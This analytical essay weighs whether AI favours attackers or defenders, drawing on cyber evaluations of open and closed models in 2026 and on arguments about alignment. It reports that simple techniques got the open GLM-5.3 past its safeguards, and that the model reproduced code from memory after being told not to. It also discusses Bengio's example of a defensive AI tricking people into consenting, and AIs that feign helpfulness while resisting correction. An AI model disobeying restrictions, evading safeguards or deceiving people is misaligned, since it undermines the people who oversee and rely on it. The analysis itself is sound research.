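In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat the attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' investments, and define the balance as the relative effectiveness of those investments. One earlier definition used a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of offense was just enough to beat $1 million of defense, $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can depend on how much both sides spend.

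Their simplest illustration is France's Maginot Line, which covered only part of the eastern border. Germany's invasion plan exploited the gap. A wall along a whole border is far more than twice as valuable as a wall along half of it, so France might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

Their software example works in a similar way. A program has N undiscovered flaws, and each side finds flaws at random, one per unit of effort. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number is

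min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker gets 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the defender has probably found a different one. The attacker's average peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all 10. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort, so equal progress could help attackers for years before it starts to help defenders.

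The pattern appears under four conditions. First, any point the defender fully covers must be safe. Second, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point. Third, until then, some gaps must remain for the attacker to exploit. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point must fail overall. The second condition is the hardest to meet in software, because programmers keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

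The paper also considers the case where both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with highly optimized tools. This favors the defender, who can fix the flaws that both sides know about. That is a good reason to give both sides the same model, as long as the defenders search first and repair what they find.

### The time it takes to fix a flaw

In that example, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender discovers it. In practice, somebody also has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats open flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it.

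Suppose 100 flaws appear each year and attackers exploit 5% of them before defenders can repair them. If AI makes flaws appear ten times faster, and speeds up repair and exploitation by the same factor, attackers still exploit 5% of flaws, but 1,000 now appear each year. Successful attacks rise from 5 to 50 a year, even though the backlog of unrepaired flaws is no larger than before. Yun and colleagues find that the increase can be more than proportional. If AI speeds up only repair and exploitation, successful attacks stay at 5 a year.

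Yun and colleagues also examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that some took an extremely long time to repair. In a simulation on the same data, a method that continually adjusted the repair effort cut the average number of unrepaired flaws by more than 90% on the same budget. Slow repair is therefore partly a problem of organization, which AI may also help with.

Theory alone doesn't settle which side AI favors in computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives the best-known argument for attackers, that they need to succeed only once while defenders must secure everything. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) says early polling of experts leans toward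 a short-term advantage for attackers, as the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve would predict. But in contests reported in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), where AI agents attacked and defended the same machines, attackers had no statistically significant advantage under the paper's stricter definitions of a successful defense. The contests didn't include the delays real organizations face in rolling out repairs.

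### When many people hold a dangerous capability

Suppose n people or groups hold an AI that could help cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of causing one in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 0.001.

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Share of attempts defense must stop to bring it down to 1% |
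|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | none |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

With 1,000 holders, a defense that stops 95% of attempts would still leave a yearly risk of about 5%.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied this formula to the survival of civilizations, giving a median survival time of about 0.7/(np) years. As a rough upper estimate of how many people might be able to use a future genetic weapon, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median would be 3.8 years. If an attack required equipment that only 2,755 entities could afford, the median would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million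 chance is an assumption, and most of those scientists could not make and deliver a weapon. But the comparison shows how much safer civilization can be when a dangerous capability is expensive.

Assuming independence can exaggerate the danger. Suppose p is 0.01 in one year out of ten, perhaps because of a war, and zero in the other nine. The average p is still 0.001, but the average yearly risk with 1,000 holders is about 10% instead of 63%, because all the attempts fall in the bad years. Copycats would raise the risk instead if a failed attempt gave other people the idea.

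Deterrence lowers p. If fear of punishment dissuades 90% of the people who would otherwise try, the risk with 1,000 holders falls from 63% to 9.5%. If defense then stops 90% of the remaining attempts, the risk is back to 1%. Deterrence and defense together can reduce the risk this much without either being nearly perfect.

The formula so far leaves out the central claim of the good-AI argument, that additional holders are also additional defenders. Suppose each holder has an independent 0.5% chance of stopping any given attempt. The yearly risk would rise to about 7% with 200 holders, then fall as more were added. A thousand holders would together stop 99.3% of attempts, which would bring the risk down to about 0.7%, slightly lower than with ten holders. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example has the same rise and fall.

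This result is the best mathematical case for wide distribution, but it requires every defender to have some chance of stopping every attack. If one attempt in twenty is impossible for anyone to stop in time, a thousand holders face a yearly risk of more than 5%, however many other attempts they catch. The defenders' small chances of stopping an attack also don't add up in this way if all the defenders have the same blind spot.

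### When one success is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares two inventions that each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. The first produces one small nuclear bomb. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. The second produces a disease that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks the second invention would probably destroy civilization within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

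Governments can learn from a bombing and prevent some later attempts, but defenders against the second invention have to be ready before the first attack.

Bostrom is also pessimistic about deterrence. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. Punishment doesn't deter them, and halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. The formula for n holders shows why. If 10,000 people hold the capability and p is 0.001, halving p lowers the yearly risk only from over 99.99% to 99.3%.

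Like Buterin, he favors speeding up protective technologies, but he notes that this is not a lasting solution if protection is much harder to develop than destruction. His general solution is much stronger global governance and enough surveillance to catch people while they are preparing an attack. He acknowledges that both carry serious dangers but says little about those dangers. Many advocates of open AI would find these measures worse than restrictions on model weights.

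Bostrom leaves it open whether such an invention is possible. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson replied that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes. The lack of data is a reasonable objection to the claim that the world is already getting more vulnerable, but it is less reassuring about a weapon nobody has built yet, for which there would be no data.

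### Why biology is harder to defend than software

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours of finishing it, although some users will install it late. A vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it reaches the public. An epidemic that starts with 100 cases and doubles every five days will reach about 100 million cases in 100 days unless something slows it down.

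Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this the center of his disagreement with the July 2026 open letter in favor of open weights. In a statement published by Anthropic, he worried that capable models might quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defense would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines. He considered the question open and wanted testing before release to answer it.

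*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes an August 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that supports Amodei's view. RAND identified five asymmetries between attack and defense in biology, of which four favor the attacker and the fifth barely favors the defender. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other open models did about as well. But this was a written test, and a person who can answer questions about laboratory work may still fail at the work itself.

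Operation Warp Speed is more encouraging than Amodei suggests. The first covid-19 vaccines received authorization within a year of the virus's discovery, although supplying the world took much longer. But researchers had designed some of them within days or weeks, and trials and production took up most of the remaining time. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would therefore remove only a small part of the delay.

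The better reply to Amodei is that defenders don't have to wait for an attack. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that a successful pandemic would be much harder to create if everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments. Buterin's air filters would work even against an unidentified disease. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. This would obstruct attackers at a physical step that AI can't perform for them. These measures would help whether or not developers published their models, but somebody would have to put them in place first.

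Bengio and colleagues think the balance between offense and defense may shift unpredictably as AI improves. They report a view that biology currently favors offense, but consider many of the questions open. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Users who download a model can remove such safeguards.

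### Persuasion and physical attack

A single propaganda success is less likely to cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues note that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing, so the volume of persuasive material could grow enormously. But people can later change their minds, and an imperfect defense such as LeCun's spam filter can still keep the harm tolerable.

Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors may favor the attacker no matter how many each side already has. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying the missile it targets, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the air to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think a defender could more plausibly stop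 every attack with drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

The war in Ukraine gives mixed evidence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that cheap drones helped Ukraine against a larger army, but that this advantage eroded once both sides had them. Cheap attacks then began to force expensive countermeasures, even though neither side had gained a lasting advantage.

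### Whom withholding delays

Even if a capability favors attackers, withholding an AI model helps only to the extent that it delays them, because they might steal the model, train their own or download a rival's. Commey analyzes this case by comparing four policies for a model that a laboratory already has. The laboratory can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, release them immediately with safeguards, or release them immediately with minimal restrictions.

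Commey divides users into three groups. When a model is withheld, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a yearly rate λS and ordinary defenders at a rate λD. The average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, these rates are 0.95 and 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months and defenders about 17. The third group, opportunistic attackers, has few ways of getting a substitute and depends mainly on easy public access.

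Commey measures the welfare from each policy as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where b is the benefit from access, H is the expected harm, ρ discounts the future, and I is a one-time loss for damage that nobody can undo, including the damage that follows from being unable to recall published weights. H rises with the adversaries' capability and with opportunistic misuse. It falls as more defenders put the model to use.

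Withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if λS is larger than λD. If the model is worth q to a user, immediate release increases the user's expected capability at time t by q·e^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the probability that the user would not yet have found a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both sides, then after one year at the baseline rates, release adds 39% of its full value for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders. It adds close to 100% for an opportunist with no substitute. Release can therefore narrow the gap between defenders and the most capable attackers while creating many new attackers.

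Commey compared the policies at the baseline and then at 2,048 other combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

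The baseline window for defenders lasts 1.72 years and gives a typical selected defender about a 72% chance of having protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, the chance in a one-year window is 11%, and even an unlimited window would hardly raise it.

Opportunistic misuse has the largest effect on the case for control. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Greater assumed benefits from openness reduced the share from 31.5% to 6.5%. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes had a smaller effect, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Safeguards can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because they still deter casual misusers.

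Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the input ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release. The paper makes a convincing case that a developer should estimate whom a restriction delays before claiming that it gives defenders more time. It gives much less guidance about biology, where the answer depends heavily on I, the irreversible loss from release. If that loss is large enough, controlled access is better than release however quickly adversaries can find a substitute, and nobody has a good estimate of the loss.

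## What capable open models did to cybersecurity in 2026

Commey's comparison depends on how long attackers must wait for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Several organizations measured that wait for hacking ability in 2026. One wait ended around the end of August, when a Chinese company published a model roughly as good at building attacks as one Anthropic had withheld from the public since April.

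### How far open models trail

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

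AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, while eight required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

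AISI's other tests used simulated company networks. On the one it describes in detail, a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders watching them, so a model that can cross one might still get caught in a real company.

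The open models were cheaper too. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4-Pro 71 times, although this wouldn't help much if it kept failing at the same step.

CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That figure comes from different tests, run by the research organization Epoch AI, so it is not good evidence that the gap widened again after July.

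The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If they can use a closed model as soon as it exists, they can find and repair flaws before attackers can download anything as good. But they won't have time to repair flaws found at the very end of the lag. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate throughout a lag of L months, and each repair takes r months to make and install everywhere, the share of those flaws they close in time is 1 − r/L, or zero if r is longer than L.

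| Time to repair and install | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 3 months | 25% | 57% | 70% |
| 6 months | none | 14% | 40% |

The narrowing AISI measured is therefore a small problem for software that updates itself within weeks and a serious one for software that takes half a year to update. Defenders can regain some of the time by repairing software faster. The table's figures also depend on defenders having access from the first day, which most did not have in 2026.

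### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and started Project Glasswing, a trusted-access program for selected defenders. AISI says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from that April, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023.

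Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and considered it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

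Z.ai made the good-AI argument for publishing the model anyway. It wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. By its count, its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had also used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Two weeks is long enough to work on a model's safeguards, but too short to fix the flaws the model can find in most software.

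Z.ai's results in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* show the model roughly matching the best closed models at finding software flaws but trailing well behind at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which measures finding and confirming flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the closed models Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, which measures attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%). This pattern is better for defenders than the reverse would be, because they need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them.

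In April, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, an older model than Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By that measure, Glasswing's defenders had a head start of about five months.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's defenders had used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They also report that simple techniques got GLM-5.3 to help with simulated attacks, despite its safeguards, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They conclude that the release significantly increases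 what malicious actors can do, but grant that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, but other testers also found the model's safeguards weak. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen an open model do better. The weak safeguards help casual criminals most, since skilled ones can remove safeguards from any open model.

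Irregular also found that memory can help models in tests of this kind. It put deliberate flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code, which makes the changed lines easier to spot. Closed models did this too, so the problem affects comparisons between open and closed models less than it affects claims about what either could find in unfamiliar software. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. This matters for defenders too, because a company that lets an AI work on its network needs the AI to obey restrictions.

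### Turning repairs into attacks

When an open-source project fixes a security flaw, it usually publishes the corrected code before most users receive the update, a delay that security specialists call the patch gap. During this gap, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. In the past, few attackers did this, because it took a lot of skill and time.

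*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 had changed this. Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user had only to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives the same figure.

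In total, the researchers spent far more than that on the Firefox work, over $100,000, because they also built a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment and ran preliminary tests. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but such a person might not be able to build the same setup. However, a criminal wouldn't need to keep the test offline, and others can reuse a working setup once somebody has built it.

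The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox needed a second flaw that nobody had made public, in addition to the published repairs. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which repaired it in the version released on October 27. The researchers expect the repair to make later attacks harder. They also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, without success.

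Firefox is one of the easier cases for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart. Anthropic examined Firefox patches in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* and found a median of 19 days between a patch's publication and the release that delivered it. Companies typically take many weeks or months to patch the software they run.

An attack works against fully updated users for the length of the gap minus the time it takes to build the attack. With a 19-day gap, an expert who needed a month would have had no time to use the attack, while an attacker with a model that needs two days has 17 days. A faster model can add at most two more days, so the length of the gap now matters much more than further progress in AI. Both Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates. If every repair went out in the next update, an attacker who needed two days to build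 the attack would have at most five to use it.

The experiment by Ament and colleagues exposes a difficulty for the third premise beyond slow repair, which is that attackers can learn where to look from the defender's repair during the patch gap. A better AI for the defender doesn't remove this problem if the delay comes from testing and shipping the update. Ament and colleagues mostly suggest changes in practice, such as keeping a repair private until it is ready to ship. They make no claim about which side AI favors overall.

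### Finding flaws and repairing them everywhere

In May 2026, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argued in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI was making repair, rather than discovery, the scarce part of computer security. They objected to counting everything a model finds as a "bug". A candidate report is only a suspicion that a flaw exists. An accepted vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers have confirmed. An exploitable vulnerability has a plausible route of attack, and a working attack may need to combine several flaws. Users become safer only when someone writes, reviews and ships a fix.

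Their cost model keeps these stages apart. Suppose a model produces N candidate reports and a fraction π of them are genuine. If C_G is the total cost of generating the reports, C_V of checking them, C_R of preparing repairs and C_T of reviewing and shipping those repairs, each accepted repair costs

(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (Nπ).

Suppose each report costs $10 to generate and $100 to check, one in five is genuine, and each genuine flaw costs another $1,000 to repair and ship. Finding a genuine flaw takes five reports, which cost $550, so each accepted repair costs $1,550. If AI made the reports free, that would fall by only $50. If many poor reports reduced the genuine share to one in twenty, with the original costs, it would more than double, to $3,200. AI can also reduce the checking and repair costs, for example by testing a suspected flaw or drafting the repair, but somebody who understands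 the program still has to approve the change.

Mozilla's experience is encouraging. Pesoli and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks. Mythos later found 271 in a single version, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026. It could repair so many because it had connected the AI to its existing system for testing reports, removing duplicates, assigning work and checking repairs.

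Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. If a project receives 20 genuine reports a month and its volunteers can repair five, it will have 180 unrepaired flaws after a year, no matter how good the AI that found them is. Pesoli and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in open source, since AI can quickly increase the number of reports while the people and money for reviewing them stay the same. Glasswing's figure of more than 10,000 flaws found therefore measures how much work defenders have, but is little guide to how much they have finished.

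A patch protects only the people who install it, so an attacker can look for hospitals that haven't updated their software. In April, Chmura forecast that attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software would probably increase over the following months.

### The October disclosures

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, includes these flaws in a wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October". He also includes flaws in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code.

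Lambert describes this as when AI's risks to computer security started to materialize. Reported hacks had also increased, and he expects the rise in newly disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off.

But he also saw developers writing fixes, and his best guess was that more people and resources were going into that work. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained, and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. The strain is evidence of effort, but whether the effort was enough depends on how many users received the fixes before they were attacked, and a count of disclosures doesn't measure that.

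Two reported attacks are hard to interpret. In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Agent software can be open even when the model behind it is closed, so this doesn't establish that open weights made the attack possible. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges were happening long before AI could help with them, so this one isn't evidence for or against open models unless we know how it happened.

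### Lambert and the word "fine"

On October 6, two weeks before the PHP repairs, Lambert had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more attacks, but he thought they would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new kind of danger. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable and which had been available for over a month with little visible effect. He said people who feared open weights had made a falsifiable prediction of substantial harm and seemed likely to be wrong.

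After the October disclosures, Lambert revisited this claim. Critics had told him that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, so he looked for examples. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. Lambert found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, and wrote that the chaos had so far mostly affected companies running large digital products.

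Wiblin's statement is the kind of prediction Lambert had in mind. Anthropic's is much weaker, because "could be severe" would still be true if nothing severe happened that year. Lambert answered that the way people hear a warning matters, not its exact wording. That is a fair complaint about public debate, but a prediction can be tested only on its actual wording.

Lambert still largely stood by his original post, though he said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and described it as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had calmly predicted a period of instability, but said his own view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance.

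Lambert's case is weakest where he infers from GLM-5.3's release that withholding Mythos was unnecessary. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been working with Mythos for almost five months. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers could have started looking for those 271 Firefox flaws on the same day as Mozilla. Withholding Mythos may therefore be part of the reason September was quiet, which would support the policy. Lambert could reply that publication would also have given Mythos to the thousands of defenders whom Glasswing left out. Nobody has measured how much they would have repaired in time.

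The absence of a disaster is stronger evidence against frequent disasters than against rare ones. Suppose a model like GLM-5.3 causes disasters at random, at an average rate of one a month. The chance of seeing none in its first two months would be e^(−2), or about 14%. At one a year, the chance would be 85%. Lambert was writing roughly two months after the release, so he had good grounds to doubt that such a model would bring down the internet within weeks, but very little evidence about the risk over several years.

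The difficulty of attributing attacks to a particular model weakens the evidence further. Blanco reported that as of October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But Z.ai has no record of what people do with downloaded copies, and a victim may not discover a break-in for months or learn which tools the intruder used.

Another, more reassuring explanation for the quiet is that attackers often have easier ways in than software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the telecommunications company Verizon in which 20% of breaches began with exploited flaws and 22% with the misuse of passwords and other credentials. If attacks through software flaws doubled and nothing else changed, breaches would rise by a fifth. That would be a bad year for security teams and would look much like the acceleration Lambert predicted. But an average over many breaches is little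 help in estimating the harm from a single flaw in software as widely used as PHP.

The comparison may soon change. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released in early November, and early results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

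## Where the good AIs are supposed to come from

The fourth premise of the good-AI argument is that defenders' AIs do what their owners intend. A hospital that uses an AI to look for flaws in its software, for example, is trusting that AI to report everything it finds. LeCun expects AIs to do what their owners intend because people set their goals. Critics who worry about misalignment object mainly to this premise. They think nobody knows how to make an AI follow its owner reliably once it is far more capable than people, so it would hardly matter how many owners are decent.

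### If nobody can make a good one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the objection its strongest form in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a largely approving response on LessWrong, states the conditions that the title omits. The claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques, and the reviewer would add only the word "probably".

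The reason is that AIs are "grown not crafted", a phrase that the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025) quotes from the institute's podcast interview with Soares. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the AI's aims into it, and very different aims can produce the same scores. An AI that wants to help its owner would pass the tests, but so would one that wants something else and gains by seeming helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to learn which kind they have only when the AI is capable enough to resist correction, and they don't expect people to get a second try.

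More AIs don't solve this problem. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if people can't get one AI to do good work for them, "adding more AIs is unlikely to help". If every developer uses methods that fail, a hundred developers produce a hundred misaligned AIs, and LeCun's AI police come from the same developers as the AIs they are supposed to stop. The objection also doesn't depend on one AI pulling far ahead of the others. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one will.

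Whether good AIs can be built depends on how hard alignment is. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle that question. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* is more optimistic, arguing that techniques similar to today's will probably be enough to make AIs about as smart, reasonable and benevolent as the writer's friends, over a period of years under normal conditions. This claim concerns roughly human-level AI, while the book is about AI well beyond it, so both could be true unless human-level AIs turned out to be good at aligning their successors.

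### Bengio's answer to the advocates

Yoshua Bengio accepts more of the good-AI argument than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In his 2023 FAQ, he agrees that AI could help people resist misused and rogue AIs, for example by detecting new pathogens, but he says this would probably require safe and aligned AI. The only AIs he would restrict access to are superhuman ones that nobody has shown to be safe.

In his 2024 essay, Bengio explains why an owner's good intentions might not carry over to the AI. Suppose the owner gives it a goal G and a written safety rule S. If the AI can easily reach G without breaking any reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If doing so is hard, Bengio expects a capable AI to find loopholes in S, a problem he had earlier compared to writing a contract. Fighting a powerful rogue AI is about as hard a goal as anyone could set. For example, a defensive AI that may not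 enter other people's computers without their consent might trick them into clicking "agree".

Knowing how to build a safe AI would not be enough either. Bengio is quite confident that people could build superhuman AIs that only answer questions and have no goals. But programmers had already turned ChatGPT into an agent with Auto-GPT, a program that used ChatGPT's answers to pursue goals. Someone could do the same with a superhuman AI built only to answer questions.

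Bengio's FAQ includes a poll that separates these dangers. It asks for the probability of four statements, assuming no relevant new regulation:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, somebody deliberately tells one to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, somebody instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
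- D: existing defenses protect people anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If A, B and C each have a probability of 50% and D has 80%, the risk is 7.5%. Solving alignment completely enough to reduce C to zero would lower the risk only to 5%, because somebody could still give an obedient AI a terrible order. Raising D to 90% instead would lower it to 3.75%. In effect, the good-AI argument is that D becomes very likely once good AIs join the defenses. But if C is likely because developers don't know how to align their AIs, the defenders' AIs have the same problem.

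### A majority or everyone

Suppose ten developers each build a very capable AI, and each AI has an independent probability q of being aligned. The table compares them with a single developer.

| q | One developer succeeds | At least one of ten | Six or more of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 0.015% | practically never |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 35% |
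| 0.99 | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

At q = 0.9, an advocate of wide distribution can correctly say that good AIs will almost certainly be in the majority, and a critic can correctly say that at least one of the ten developers will probably fail. They disagree about whether the good AIs can stop the bad ones, which depends on the offense–defense balance. If a single misaligned AI can release an epidemic that nobody can contain, all ten developers have to succeed.

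At q = 0.1, a majority of ten developers succeeds about once in 7,000 cases, compared with one in ten for a single developer. Distribution would still help if one aligned AI could protect people from nine misaligned ones, perhaps by deciding the outcome of a fight among them, but that seems doubtful.

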